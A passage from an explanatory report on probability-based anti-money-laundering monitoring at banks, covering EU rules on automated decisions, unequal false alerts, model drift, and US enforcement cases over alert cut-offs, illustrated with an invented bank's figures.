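If the bank closed every account above its 2% cut-off, 4,400 customers who were not even worth investigating would lose their accounts. If it reviewed only the 300 customers who score 0.50 or more, it would find 210 of the 600 cases.

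Filing a SAR shouldn't automatically lead to closure either, because suspicion is a much lower standard than an 80% probability. According to the Dutch Banking Association, a bank that has filed a report must take appropriate measures in line with its own risk appetite, which leaves room to keep the account open and watch it more closely. Reversible steps also need less evidence, so a bank could reasonably hold one transfer for a day on facts that would not justify closing the account.

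### What EU law lets software decide

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits automated decisions in every industry. According to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, Article 22 in principle prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

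From 10 July 2027, banks will also have to follow the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which supplements the GDPR, according to Nonnemann, in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*. The relevant provision is the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024). It lets a bank take decisions that result from automated processes, or from processes involving AI, on these conditions:

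- The system uses only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, which covers checks on who customers are and how they use their accounts.
- There is "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to increase or reduce due diligence.
- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a SAR.

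Article 22 applies only if software alone made the decision, whereas Article 76 also covers decisions in which AI played a part. A bank therefore cannot avoid giving an explanation under Article 76 just by showing that an employee was involved.

| Act | Does Article 76 require a person? | Does it give a right to an explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the bank's own records | Not listed | Doubtful, because the review may have to stay secret |
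| Increasing due diligence, for example by asking for more documents | Yes | Yes |
| Filing a SAR | Not listed | No |
| Closing an account | Yes | Yes, unless the exception for SARs applies |

Surprisingly, the list leaves out SARs, so Article 76 as worded would let software file them. The Dutch Banking Association says strict quality checks would be essential if models ever filed reports themselves. Article 22 might still prohibit automatic filing if a report affects the customer significantly enough.

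Automatic blocks are another unclear case. The association reads Article 76 as covering any blocked transaction, but the text mentions only occasional transactions, meaning those outside an ongoing relationship with the bank. Article 76 may therefore not apply when a model freezes a regular customer's account on a Friday night. But a customer who cannot buy food until Monday is significantly affected, so Article 22 probably applies. A bank would be safer having someone on duty to approve such blocks.

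Article 76 does not define "meaningful". If staff approved all 300 proposed closures after two minutes on each, it would be hard to defend their involvement as meaningful. The reviewer needs enough time, access to the facts behind the score and the authority to reject the closure. A low rejection rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since the proposals may be good. The bank can test reviewers by adding a few cases that it knows should stay open.

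Article 22 may change. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating position from June, would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would matter more to lenders than to monitoring teams, because banks monitor customers mainly to comply with the law.

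### When producing a probability is itself a decision

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that a company can be making a decision even if it only calculates a score. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a probability that a person will repay. After a lender refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and said that the lender had made the decision.

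The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. Without this ruling, the applicant would have had no recourse, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency could say that it had made no decision.

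The nearest equivalent to *SCHUFA* in monitoring is a vendor that scores customers for several banks. If the banks close nearly every account above a certain score, the vendor is probably making the decision under Article 22. The same reasoning should apply when a bank's own staff approve whatever its model proposes, although *SCHUFA* involved two separate companies.

A score that only leads an analyst to open a file is less likely to count. The bank uses the score to choose whom to review, but that choice alone barely affects the customer, and analysts at the invented bank clear most of the customers they review. The score would be more likely to count if every alert automatically triggered a request for documents and a block on the account of anyone who didn't answer.

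### What explanation the customer can demand

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what explanation a person is owed for an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the company had used and how, in a form she could understand. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation, could be enough. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be.

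The court also ruled that a company wanting to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

A Dutch case shows how little of this may reach a bank customer. The monitoring system at bunq, an online bank, flagged a payment by Brenno de Winter, a cybersecurity expert and privacy activist. The bank asked him to document his income, then blocked his account before his deadline to respond. It lifted the block on the day he sent the documents. He asked for the data behind these decisions and for the logic of the system.

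The Hague District Court largely sided with bunq on 9 September 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *The Dutch Hague Court upholds Bunq's decision in GDPR data access case*. The court accepted that an algorithm had generated the alert without human involvement. But employees had decided to investigate and carried out every later step, so the court found no automated decision and no duty to reveal the system's logic. It also let bunq withhold its reasons for the investigation under a Dutch exception for preventing crime. De Winter did know his risk score and that a payment had triggered the investigation, because bunq had told him, and he could see all his payments.

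The Dutch trade magazine Computable reports that De Winter announced an appeal. He argues that bunq also uses algorithms to rate its customers' risk, which would go further than checking payments. He also cites bunq's earlier dispute with the Dutch central bank, in which bunq's use of AI came up.

The ruling seems right that an alert alone is not a decision, but its reasoning about the steps that followed is weaker. Under *SCHUFA*, it matters how heavily employees relied on the alert, and they may have relied on it heavily even though they carried out each step. The ruling also predates *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*. A&O Shearman suggests that a bank could also withhold its detection logic under the GDPR's protection for the rights of others. Since *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*, a bank that relied on trade secrets in this way would have to let an authority or court see the material.

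From July 2027, a customer in De Winter's position could also rely on Article 76. The bank increased its due diligence after an automated alert, so the customer would have a claim to an explanation even though employees made the decision.

### Where the AI Act stands

The EU's AI Act puts strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, which will usually not include monitoring models. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, with an exception for detecting fraud. In non-binding draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission said that this exception does not cover anti-money-laundering checks. However, DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains that these checks are often outside the high-risk category anyway, because they are not meant to assess creditworthiness.

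A bank could lose this advantage by reusing a score for lending. According to the law firm William Fry, an anti-money-laundering system can become high-risk if the bank also intends it for credit assessment. That reuse would probably also break Article 76, which prohibits processing such data for commercial purposes. The requirements for the listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), after a 2026 amendment delayed them.

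The Dutch Banking Association sees no gap in protection, because the GDPR and the new regulation already have safeguards for these systems. This is partly true, but many of those safeguards depend on the customer knowing what to challenge.

### Contesting a decision when the grounds are secret

*Article 73 Prohibition of disclosure* (2024), another part of the new European Union regulation, prohibits a bank from telling a customer that it has filed or will file a SAR, or that it is assessing or has assessed the customer's activity for suspicion. Read strictly, this could even prohibit a bank from saying that its system flagged a payment, as bunq told De Winter.

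There are good reasons for this secrecy. A launderer who learns of a report can move the money or destroy records. Revealing the detection logic may do wider damage. The most useful explanation for an honest customer might be that three cash deposits instead of four would not have raised an alert, but a launderer would also learn from it exactly what to change.

This secrecy harms innocent customers. In one complaint to Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, bunq had closed an account less than six weeks after it was opened. According to Kifid's *Uitspraak 2025 0043* (2025), the bank told the customer that it had noticed "unusual activities and discrepancies" in how the account was used. An honest customer cannot answer such a statement because it does not identify a payment to explain.

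The scope of the exception for SARs in Article 76 is unclear. On a narrow reading, the bank can refuse to explain the report itself but still has to explain why it closed the account. On a broad reading, it can refuse any explanation that would reveal the report. The ban on disclosure supports the broad reading. But if the exception always covered closures that followed a SAR, many of the customers who most need an explanation would have no right to one.

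A bank can avoid some of this conflict by asking about facts before it acts. It can ask where the €38,000 in cash came from without mentioning a score, a limit or a suspicion. If the customer sends papers for a house sale, the bank has evidence of a possible source. If the customer sends nothing, the bank can give the lack of an answer as its reason for closing the account, provided that is the real reason. If the bank cannot state any reason, it should require stronger evidence and have someone who did not work on the case approve the closure.

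A customer who cannot see the grounds can ask the data-protection authority to check whether the bank processed the data lawfully, and can also go to court, according to a recital to the regulation quoted by the Dutch Banking Association. The authority should be able to tell the customer whether the processing was lawful and confirm that it made the necessary checks. It could find, for example, that the model used data it should not have had, or that nobody meaningfully reviewed the closure.

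This remedy is limited because the authority checks how data was processed, not whether the customer is a launderer. The data can be lawful and accurate while the suspicion is mistaken. A complaints body can consider the closure itself but may not be able to enforce its view. In the Kifid case, the customer had chosen non-binding advice, so neither side could hold the other to the ruling. The Dutch Banking Association says banks "may consider" mechanisms such as complaints procedures where appropriate, but this is too weak for decisions covered by Article 76, which gives customers a right to challenge them.

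Privacy First (2026), a Dutch campaign group, told AMLA that its draft guidelines on monitoring take no account of the people being monitored and should ban automated risk profiling. The group also wants much lighter checks on low-risk customers. Its complaint about customers' position is fair, given how little they can find out. But a ban on automated tools for detecting crime could also cover the €10,000 cash rule, and banks cannot read every payment by hand. Banks would also need some way to decide which customers are low-risk before applying lighter checks.

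### Measuring unequal false alerts

The bank can measure whether a model burdens one group more than another, which individual complaints cannot show. The Dutch Banking Association suggests two measures. Alert volume parity compares each group's share of alerts with its share of customers. False positive rate parity compares how often each group's customers get an alert when they are not worth investigating.

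Suppose that a fifth of the invented bank's customers are foreign nationals:

| | Foreign nationals | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Worth investigating | 400 | 600 |
| Alerts | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Investigation-worthy customers among them | 240 | 360 |
| False alerts | 1,760 | 2,640 |
| Precision | 12% | 12% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 0.88% | 0.33% |

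Alerts are equally reliable for foreign nationals and citizens, and the model finds the same share of cases in each group. But foreign nationals are 20% of customers and receive 40% of alerts. Among customers who have done nothing worth investigating, foreign nationals are 2.7 times as likely as citizens to get an alert.

A real bank can measure this gap more easily than recall. It knows which alerts proved false, and very few customers are worth investigating, so it can divide each group's false alerts by the group's total number of customers with almost no error.

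The gap follows from the base rates. If *b* is a group's base rate, then:

false positive rate = recall × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − precision)/precision

If precision and recall are the same in both groups but the base rate *b* is not, the false positive rates have to differ. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017 in work on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Journalists had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to get a high score. The tool's developer replied that scores were equally reliable for both groups. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for calibration. If scores are calibrated in each group, the groups' average errors cannot match both among people with the outcome and among people without it, unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

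The bank could equalise the false positive rates by using separate cut-offs for citizens and foreign nationals, an option the Dutch Banking Association mentions. Raising the cut-off for foreign nationals until their rate fell to 0.33% would leave about 660 false alerts. If the remaining alerts contained 150 cases, the bank would miss 90 more than before. Lowering the cut-off for citizens instead would add about 4,400 false alerts, at a cost of €220,000, but also find some more cases. Either way, the bank would treat two people with the same score differently because of their nationality, which might itself be unlawful discrimination.

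A better model would help more. If precision rose to 50% in both groups with the same recall, false alerts on foreign nationals would fall from 1,760 to 240. The ratio between the groups would stay at 2.7, but far fewer people would be affected. One way to raise precision is to find the features that cause the false alerts. For example, a feature that counts all transfers to certain countries will flag customers who support their parents there. Comparing those transfers with the customer's wages may flag fewer of them.

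All this assumes that the base rates are accurate. But they come from analysts' decisions, which may be biased, as the Dutch auditors' finding about foreign-sounding surnames suggests. Suppose analysts judged foreign nationals more harshly, and only 150 of the 400 were worth investigating. Both groups would then have the same base rate, 0.075%. At 60% recall, the 2,000 alerts would contain 90 real cases, so their precision would be 4.5%, but the bank would still calculate it as 12%. To detect this, the bank can have experienced analysts re-review a sample from both groups with names and nationalities hidden, as far as the payments allow.

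A bank may not have the data to test a model for bias against some groups. Ethnic origin and religion are special categories of data under the GDPR, which generally prohibits processing them. Article 76 allows it where "strictly necessary" to prevent money laundering or terrorist financing, with safeguards that include telling customers and avoiding discriminatory decisions. Testing a model for bias may not meet that condition. According to *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026), the Dutch data-protection authority told the finance ministry that the tax authority may use such data in exceptional cases to check for discrimination, but banks cannot assume that the same applies to them.

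The bank should also compare the groups at each later step, because a false alert does little harm if an analyst closes it without contacting the customer. Suppose analysts ask for documents after half of the false alerts on foreign nationals but only a quarter of those on citizens. They would then ask 880 innocent foreign nationals and 660 innocent citizens. An innocent foreign national would be 5.3 times as likely as an innocent citizen to be asked for documents, because the analysts' decisions double the disparity in the model's false alerts.

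## Testing the system in use and acting on the results

A bank estimates precision, recall and unequal false alerts from the customers and payments it has when it tests the model. Afterwards, customers change how they pay, the bank sells new products and launderers find new methods. A bank that does not check for this gradual change, which statisticians call drift, can keep a cut-off long after the reasons for choosing it no longer apply.

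### What to watch after launch

Precision is the easiest measure to follow because it can be calculated from finished reviews. The invented bank's model should find about 50 cases a month among 417 alerts. If precision fell from 12% to 9%, it would find about 38. Chance alone would produce a month that low about once every two years, so one such month is weak evidence of a decline. Over a quarter, the model would find about 113 cases instead of 150, a shortfall that chance alone would almost never produce.

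Precision can also stay the same when the model develops a fault. If the model detected half as many cases and raised half as many false alerts, precision would stay at 12%, so the bank has to track the number of cases detected too. Precision can fall even when the model has not changed, for example because analysts have become stricter about what they escalate.

To track recall, the bank has to repeat its sampling below the cut-off. At launch, 1,000 reviews of customers scoring between 1% and 2% found 15 worth investigating. Finding 20 in another 1,000 reviews would be no real evidence of change, but finding 40 would be.

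Changes in customer behaviour show up in the features, such as average cash deposits or the share of customers who send money abroad. The bank knows about some changes before any data arrive, because it decided on them itself. In its *Consent Order* of December 2024, the OCC, a US bank regulator, told Bank of America to write down how it would adjust its monitoring whenever it entered a new line of business.

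The distribution of scores gives the earliest warning because the bank has new scores every night. Reviews take weeks to finish, and a sample takes special effort.

### The Population Stability Index

Banks commonly measure a change in scores with the Population Stability Index (PSI), which lenders have long used for credit scores. The bank divides the scores into bands and compares each band's share at launch with its share now:

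PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ*/*eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the share of scores in band *i* at launch, *aᵢ* is the share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors always have the same sign, so a band adds to the total whether its share has risen or fallen. The index is zero only if every share is the same as at launch. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change.

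Suppose the invented bank compares its latest alerts with those at launch:

| Score | Share of alerts at launch | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 70% | 45% | 0.11 |
| 10% to 50% | 24% | 37% | 0.06 |
| 50% or more | 6% | 18% | 0.13 |

The total is 0.30, which exceeds the 0.25 limit. One possible cause is a payments feed that has begun to count every cash deposit twice. Another is a laundering network that has opened accounts at the bank, in which case the model is working correctly. The bank may also have taken over a rival with many restaurant customers. The PSI is 0.30 in all three cases because it measures how far the scores have moved, not whether they are right.

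To tell these causes apart, the bank can calculate the PSI of each feature, which shows what has changed, and then look at finished reviews. At launch, 70% of the customers scoring 50% or more were worth investigating. If that is still true, the scores are probably sound and more customers are worth investigating. If the figure has dropped to 25%, something is inflating the scores. If the cause is the laundering network, switching the model off as soon as the PSI passed 0.25 would be a mistake.

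A low PSI can also be misleading. If launderers adopt a method that no feature measures, recall may fall without any change in the scores. The index can also miss a large change in the scores that matter most. Suppose the bank's alerts doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 and the bands just below the cut-off grew by a quarter to a half. Across all one million customers, the PSI would be only about 0.01, because over 90% of them would still score below 0.1%. The bank should therefore calculate the index separately for alerts, as in the table, and count the alerts too.

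Small samples cause the opposite error. With ten equal bands and 40 alerts in a month, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.2.

### Merrill Lynch and the 20-point cut-off

Monitoring these figures is useful only if someone acts on them. In June 2026 the US securities regulator, the SEC, penalised the brokerage Merrill Lynch over a cut-off that the firm's own tests had shown to be wrong.

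Merrill relied on the monitoring system of its parent, Bank of America. Software called Event Processor grouped alerts from automated monitoring and from staff, and gave each group a score. Investigators looked only into groups with 20 points or more. A group's score could rise if related alerts came in. Otherwise, alerts dropped out of the system after 13 months without an investigation.

The two firms regularly sampled groups below the 20-point cut-off. From at least April 2020, the samples showed high SAR yields for some of these groups, sometimes higher than for groups above the cut-off. The firms did not change the cut-off until December 2023.

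Merrill failed to report activity involving hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of it was fairly obvious. According to the SEC, it included cash transactions that looked like structuring, transfers of large round sums, and activity by people named in earlier SARs.

Merrill settled without admitting the findings, accepted a censure and paid $7.5 million. This was its third settlement with the SEC over missing SARs, after others in 2017 and 2023. The SEC took into account that the firms had lowered the cut-off and reviewed past groups, which led Merrill to file many SARs.

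The SEC calls the 20-point figure a "numeric risk score" and does not mention probability or machine learning. Twenty points does not mean a 20% chance, and the case does not show a machine-learning model failing. If the score had been a well-calibrated probability, groups below the cut-off could not consistently have had higher yields than groups above it.

The Merrill case still matters to a bank with a calibrated model, because setting a cut-off on any score means deciding not to investigate some customers. Such a bank may even be more exposed than Merrill was, since its scores already estimate the yield below the cut-off, which Merrill had to take samples to learn.

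### When a sample becomes a reason to suspect

The most important finding for other firms is the SEC's conclusion that, because of the samples, Merrill "knew, suspected or had reason to suspect" that certain groups under 20 points would lead to SARs if investigated. This is the wording of the legal test for filing a SAR, and the SEC applied it to purely statistical knowledge.

One objection is that the rule concerns a particular transaction. A sample might show that 30 in every 100 groups are reportable without showing which 30, so the firm would not know which groups to file SARs on. One of the legal grounds also requires a search for a reasonable explanation, which nobody had done.

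The SEC's reading is still reasonable. "Reason to suspect" depends on the facts a firm has, and Merrill already had the transactions in its records and knew from the samples where to look. If a firm could avoid the duty by not looking, a cut-off would protect it more the more transactions it excluded from review. The later review confirmed that the facts were there, since it produced the missing SARs. But the case settled, so no court has tested the argument.

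The finding must have limits. The invented bank expects about 180 customers worth investigating among the 60,000 who score between 0.1% and 1%. If knowing that a group contains some reportable cases were enough to require a review of everyone in it, the bank would have to review all 60,000, and then the 925,000 who score lower, and no cut-off would be lawful.

The SEC did not publish Merrill's yields or say what yield is too high. Its findings concern "certain" groups with high yields, so the case does not support reviewing everyone. Without an official figure, a firm can still draw a sensible limit from its own practice. If it investigates groups that score 25 and lead to a SAR one time in ten, it cannot easily explain why it ignores groups that lead to a SAR one time in seven just because they score 15.

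### What Bank of America paid

In the December 2024 order, the OCC, the bank's main supervisor, found a systemic failure to set suitable limits for when alerts should lead to an investigation. Those limits probably include the 20-point cut-off. The OCC also found that the bank had too few resources for investigations. Bloomberg Law's *BofA Reaches Anti-Money-Laundering Consent Agreement With OCC* (2024) reported that the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid no penalty at the time.

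The penalties came in October 2026. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) reports that the OCC found that the bank had known for years it was failing to pass potentially suspicious activity to investigators, and that it was still failing to do so more than a year after the order. The bank had completed few of the important steps it had agreed to.

The amounts overlap, so adding them all up gives a total that is far too high:

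| Authority | Penalty | How it relates to the others |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, June 2026 | $7.5 million | Separate, paid by Merrill |
| OCC, October 2026 | $750 million | Counts towards FinCEN's penalty |
| FinCEN, October 2026 | $1.2 billion | Includes the OCC's $750 million, which leaves $450 million |
| Office of Foreign Assets Control, October 2026 | $11.66 million | Separate, for apparent sanctions violations |

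The October total is therefore about $1.21 billion, not $1.96 billion, as TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration’s Anti-Corruption Priorities* explains.

Nobody can say how much of the penalty was for the cut-off. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* covers January 2018 to July 2025. In it, the bank admitted wilful violations, a term that here includes reckless disregard, including failures in its checks on accounts for foreign banks as well as in its SARs. The bank reported more than $5 billion of suspicious transactions late, according to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026). The OCC also criticised its training, the expertise of its compliance staff and its audits.

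Akiva reports in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* that Treasury investigators found the bank relied heavily on police inquiries and warnings from other institutions to notice suspicious activity. The bank replied that it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in fixing the problems.

The Law360 article *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* treats the case as a warning about poor oversight of monitoring technology. That is fair for the system as a whole. But the tests of the cut-off worked, and the people who received the results did not act on them, so better software would not have helped much with that problem.

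### A triage system that closed too many alerts

A much smaller bank had a similar problem at an earlier stage. Community Federal Savings Bank (CFSB), in New York, has about $866 million in assets but handles payments for financial technology companies such as Wise. In its *Consent Order* for CFSB, signed in April 2026, the OCC found that faults in an automated triage system's logic, data and methodology had led it to close alerts that needed further review. The system closed "a very high percentage" of all alerts. CFSB neither admitted nor denied the findings.

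| | Bank of America and Merrill Lynch | CFSB |
|---|---|---|
| Why nobody investigated the alerts | Their group scored under 20 points | The triage system closed them |
| What the firm's own tests had shown | High SAR yields below the cut-off | The OCC mentions no such tests, and the internal auditor missed the weaknesses |
| Review of past cases | Yes | Yes |
| Money penalty | Yes | None in the order |

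The OCC doesn't give the percentage of alerts closed, and a high one isn't necessarily a fault. If only 5% of a bank's alerts are worth investigating, a perfect triage system would close the other 95%. The system's quality depends on how many of the closed alerts deserved a review.

CFSB is also an example of drift. It had greatly expanded its payment processing since 2020, including cross-border payments, without adequately adjusting its monitoring to the new risks. A PSI would probably have shown the change in its transactions, but the managers who signed up the new clients already knew about it. *Community Banks Order Signals Fintech Partnership Scrutiny* (2026), by the law firm Bradley, advises banks to assess the added risk before they take on a payments partner, and to check that their staff and technology can cope.

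CFSB told American Banker (*Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*) that it had begun improving its compliance well before the order and that the work was well underway. An outside consultant must now review past transactions, including those behind alerts that the system closed.

### Whether penalties discourage sampling

Based on these two cases, a cautious lawyer could advise a bank not to sample. Merrill's own analyses gave the SEC its evidence of what the firm knew, while CFSB, where the OCC described no such analyses, has paid nothing.

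Two cases are not enough to support that advice, especially when the firms differ so much. Bank of America is thousands of times larger than CFSB, its failures lasted for years, and it did not fully comply with an order it had already agreed to. The OCC can still take further action against CFSB.

Not sampling also carries regulatory risk. U.S. Bank stopped sampling beyond its alert caps in 2012, and the authorities later treated this as part of the misconduct. The OCC counted weak independent testing among CFSB's faults, and its order for Bank of America requires periodic testing. A bank that has never tested its cut-off cannot show a supervisor why the cut-off is reasonable.

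The SEC penalised Merrill for missing SARs after its samples had shown where they were, not for finding the problem. Sampling worsens a bank's position only if the bank fails to act on the results. A bank that samples and promptly corrects its cut-off is in a much better position than one that never looked.

This answer is incomplete because a bank cannot know in advance what consequences a sample will have. Managers who are short of analysts may avoid testing for fear of having to review ten thousand customers, or they could order samples too small to reveal any problems. Supervisors can reduce this temptation by being clearly more lenient with banks that report and correct their own mistakes, and the programme rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 may help if it reserves some penalties for serious failures. The SEC gave Merrill credit for its corrections, but Merrill made them too late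 to show how the SEC would treat a firm that acted within a month.

### What to do when a test goes badly

A bank should decide what counts as a bad result before it draws the sample. For the invented bank, reviews break even at a yield of 2%, so the bank should investigate any band or recognisable group below the cut-off with a yield above 2%. If the low end of the 95% range is also above 2%, it should change something.

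Suppose a year after launch, the bank again reviews 1,000 customers scoring between 1% and 2% and finds 40 worth investigating. The yield is 4%, with a range of about 3% to 5.4%, so about 400 of the 10,000 customers in the band are probably worth investigating, up from 150.

The bank has to deal with the 40 customers first. If analysts suspect any of them, it must report them within the usual legal deadline, whatever it later decides about the cut-off. For the rest, no general rule sets a timetable, but something like this would be reasonable:

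| Deadline | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 working days | Head of the sampling team | Tells the compliance officer, the model's owner and its validator in writing |
| 2 weeks | Validator | Checks the sample and the data, and looks for what the missed cases have in common |
| 30 days | Compliance officer | Changes the cut-off or records why not, and starts a review of past cases |
| 60 days | Board | Receives the result, the decision and the expected number of missed cases |
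| 6 months | Reviewers who did not set the cut-off | Finish the review of past cases and report to the board |

The compliance officer can ask for a larger sample if the result is unclear, but the 30 days should keep running. Otherwise a bank can go on sampling for years, as Merrill did, and treat each new analysis as a reason to wait for the next.

The board should get the validator's findings unedited, so that managers cannot soften them, as a manager did at U.S. Bank. The OCC requires Bank of America's board to receive a written report of every instance in which faulty data, models or limits kept potentially suspicious activity from review. The report must also cover the correction and the test that confirmed it worked.

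**Changing the cut-off.** Lowering it to 1% would send all 10,000 customers to analysts, at a cost of €500,000. At €2,500 per missed case, finding 400 cases is worth €1 million, so this would pay. But the validator may find something cheaper. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 sampled customers received money through a payment app the bank launched in the spring, and that 30 of the 40 cases were among them:

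| | Customers in the band | Yield | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the new app | 2,000 | 15% | 300 |
| Did not use it | 8,000 | 1.25% | 100 |

The bank can send the 2,000 app users for review at a cost of €100,000 and leave the cut-off at 2% for everyone else, whose yield is still too low to justify a review. A temporary rule can do this within days, while retraining the model may take months. The extra reviews would need about one more analyst for a year. If the bank cannot find one immediately, it should start with the customers who most resemble the 30 known cases and record how many are still waiting.

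**Reviewing past cases.** The new rule helps only with customers the bank scores from now on, so the bank also has to look again at those it has passed over since the problem began. The problem probably began when the app launched, but the bank could check this with a small sample from each earlier quarter. The review should include customers who have since left and alerts that the system has retired, so the bank must have kept the records of both.

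The orders for both banks require the consultant who reviews past cases to list every SAR recommendation, with the bank's reasons for any it rejects. The consultant for Bank of America must also send any draft of the report directly to the OCC's examiner. A bank running its own review could keep the same list, which would make it harder to dismiss awkward cases quietly.

Finally, the bank should take a new sample below the changed cut-off. If the yield among app users in that sample is under 2%, the correction has probably worked. If not, the deadlines start again.

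## How supervisors examine a system that works by probabilities

Bank examiners have long checked whether a bank followed its own rules. If they examine a model the same way, they can pass a poor monitoring system and fail a better one.

### Two examinations of the same bank

Suppose an examiner visits the invented bank while it still uses its old rules. The examiner picks 50 cash deposits above €10,000 from the payment records and checks that, for each one, the system raised an alert, an analyst reviewed it on time and the file gives a reason for the decision. All 50 pass, so the examiner finds nothing wrong, even though the bank is finding only 400 of the 1,000 customers worth investigating.

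A year later the bank has switched to its model and kept only the rules for structuring and terrorist financing. The examiner repeats the test and finds no alert for 45 of the 50 deposits. The examination report lists 45 failures, although the bank now finds 646 cases from less than a third as many alerts as before.

This checklist examination is quick, two examiners will usually get the same result, and it can expose serious faults, such as the thousands of wire-transfer alerts that nobody reviewed at U.S. Bank. Examiners should keep using it for fixed duties, such as currency reports and the deadlines for filing SARs. But it cannot show how many cases a bank misses, because it covers only the activity that the bank's rules already cover.

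An outcome examination covers the system's error rates, its coverage of each crime, the reasons for the cut-off and the bank's response to its own tests. The examiner could ask for these documents:

| Document | Questions |
|---|---|
| The bank's risk assessment and its list of crimes and features | Which crimes does the bank expect to encounter, and which of them does no feature measure? |
| Results for each type of crime | How many cases did the model and the remaining rules find, and how many did tests show they missed? |
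| The record of the cut-off | What did the bank assume a review and a miss would cost? Had the person who approved the cut-off seen the expected number of misses? |
| Staff budgets and the backlog of alerts | Did the cut-off rise when analysts left? |
| Raw results of sampling below the cut-off | How did the bank choose the customers, how thorough were the reviews and how uncertain is the estimate? |
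| The comparison of the model with the old rules | Which cases did the switch lose, and what did they have in common? |
| A log of bad test results | Who learned of each result, when, and what did they change? |
| The validator's report | Which objections did the bank reject, and why? |
| False alerts by customer group | Does the system burden one group more than others, and has the bank looked for the cause? |
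| Five customer files of the examiner's choice | Can the bank reproduce the score, the reasons for it and the decision? |

The bank wrote all of these documents, so the examiner has to test some of them. An efficient way is to re-review customers whom the bank sampled and cleared. In the band scoring from 1% to 2%, the invented bank reviewed 1,000 customers, found 15 worth investigating and cleared 985. Suppose the examiner's team reviews 200 of those 985 and finds four that the analysts should have escalated. That suggests about 20 such mistakes among all 985, which would make the true yield about 3.5% instead of 1.5%. The range is wide, from about 2% to 6.5%, but nearly all of it is above the 2% at which a review pays for itself. The cut-off is therefore probably too high, and the bank's review of its sample was too lenient.

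The examiner should be slower to dispute the bank's cost estimates. If the bank values a missed case at €2,500 and the examiner would value it at €4,000, neither can prove the other wrong. The examiner has stronger grounds to object if the bank's figure is absurd, such as €100, or if the bank ignores its own figure. A bank that sets its cut-off at 2% but does not review a group with a 4% yield is not following its own standard.

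Outcome examinations take longer and need more skilled staff. A bank can also learn to present its estimates flatteringly, which is harder to do with a record of whether a rule raised an alert. An examiner can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by asking for raw counts and choosing the files personally.

### Judging one missed case

A supervisor will often start with a scandal, such as a convicted launderer who used the same bank for years without being reported. The case alone does not prove that monitoring failed, though it can look like proof.

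A single missed customer is weak evidence that a system is faulty. The invented bank's system misses about 35% of the customers worth investigating even when it works as intended. Suppose a faulty system would miss 60%, and the examiner initially sees a 10% chance that this one is faulty. A miss is 1.7 times as likely under a faulty system, so by Bayes' rule one miss raises the probability of a fault to only 16%. If the police named five unrelated customers and the bank had missed all five, that probability would rise to about 61%.

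This calculation is valid only if the police named the customers regardless of whether the bank had caught them. Newspapers mostly write about launderers whom a bank missed, so a newspaper story is even weaker evidence of the system's recall.

The details of a case can reveal much more than the fact of the miss. The examiner should therefore have the bank reconstruct what it knew about the customer at the time:

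| What the records show | What it probably means |
|---|---|
| Correct data, a score below the cut-off and no pattern among similar customers | An expected miss |
| Correct data, a low score and many similar customers who are worth investigating | A blind spot in the model |
| Missing or wrong data | A fault that affects other customers too |
| An alert that an analyst closed | A reasonable decision or a careless one, depending on what the analyst knew |
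| A branch employee's suspicion that the bank never reported | A possible breach of the law, whatever the score |
| A test that had already pointed to this group | A failure by managers to act |

Suppose a court convicts a florist of laundering €400,000 through the invented bank. The bank's data on the florist were correct, but the model gave a score of 0.8%, well below the cut-off. The examiner asks the bank to review 100 similar customers, all new shops that deposit cash and pay suppliers abroad. If one proves worth investigating, the examiner has no good evidence that the model underrates such customers, although the true share worth investigating could still be as high as 5%. If seven do, the true share is probably between 3% and 14%, so the bank should review the whole group and correct the model.

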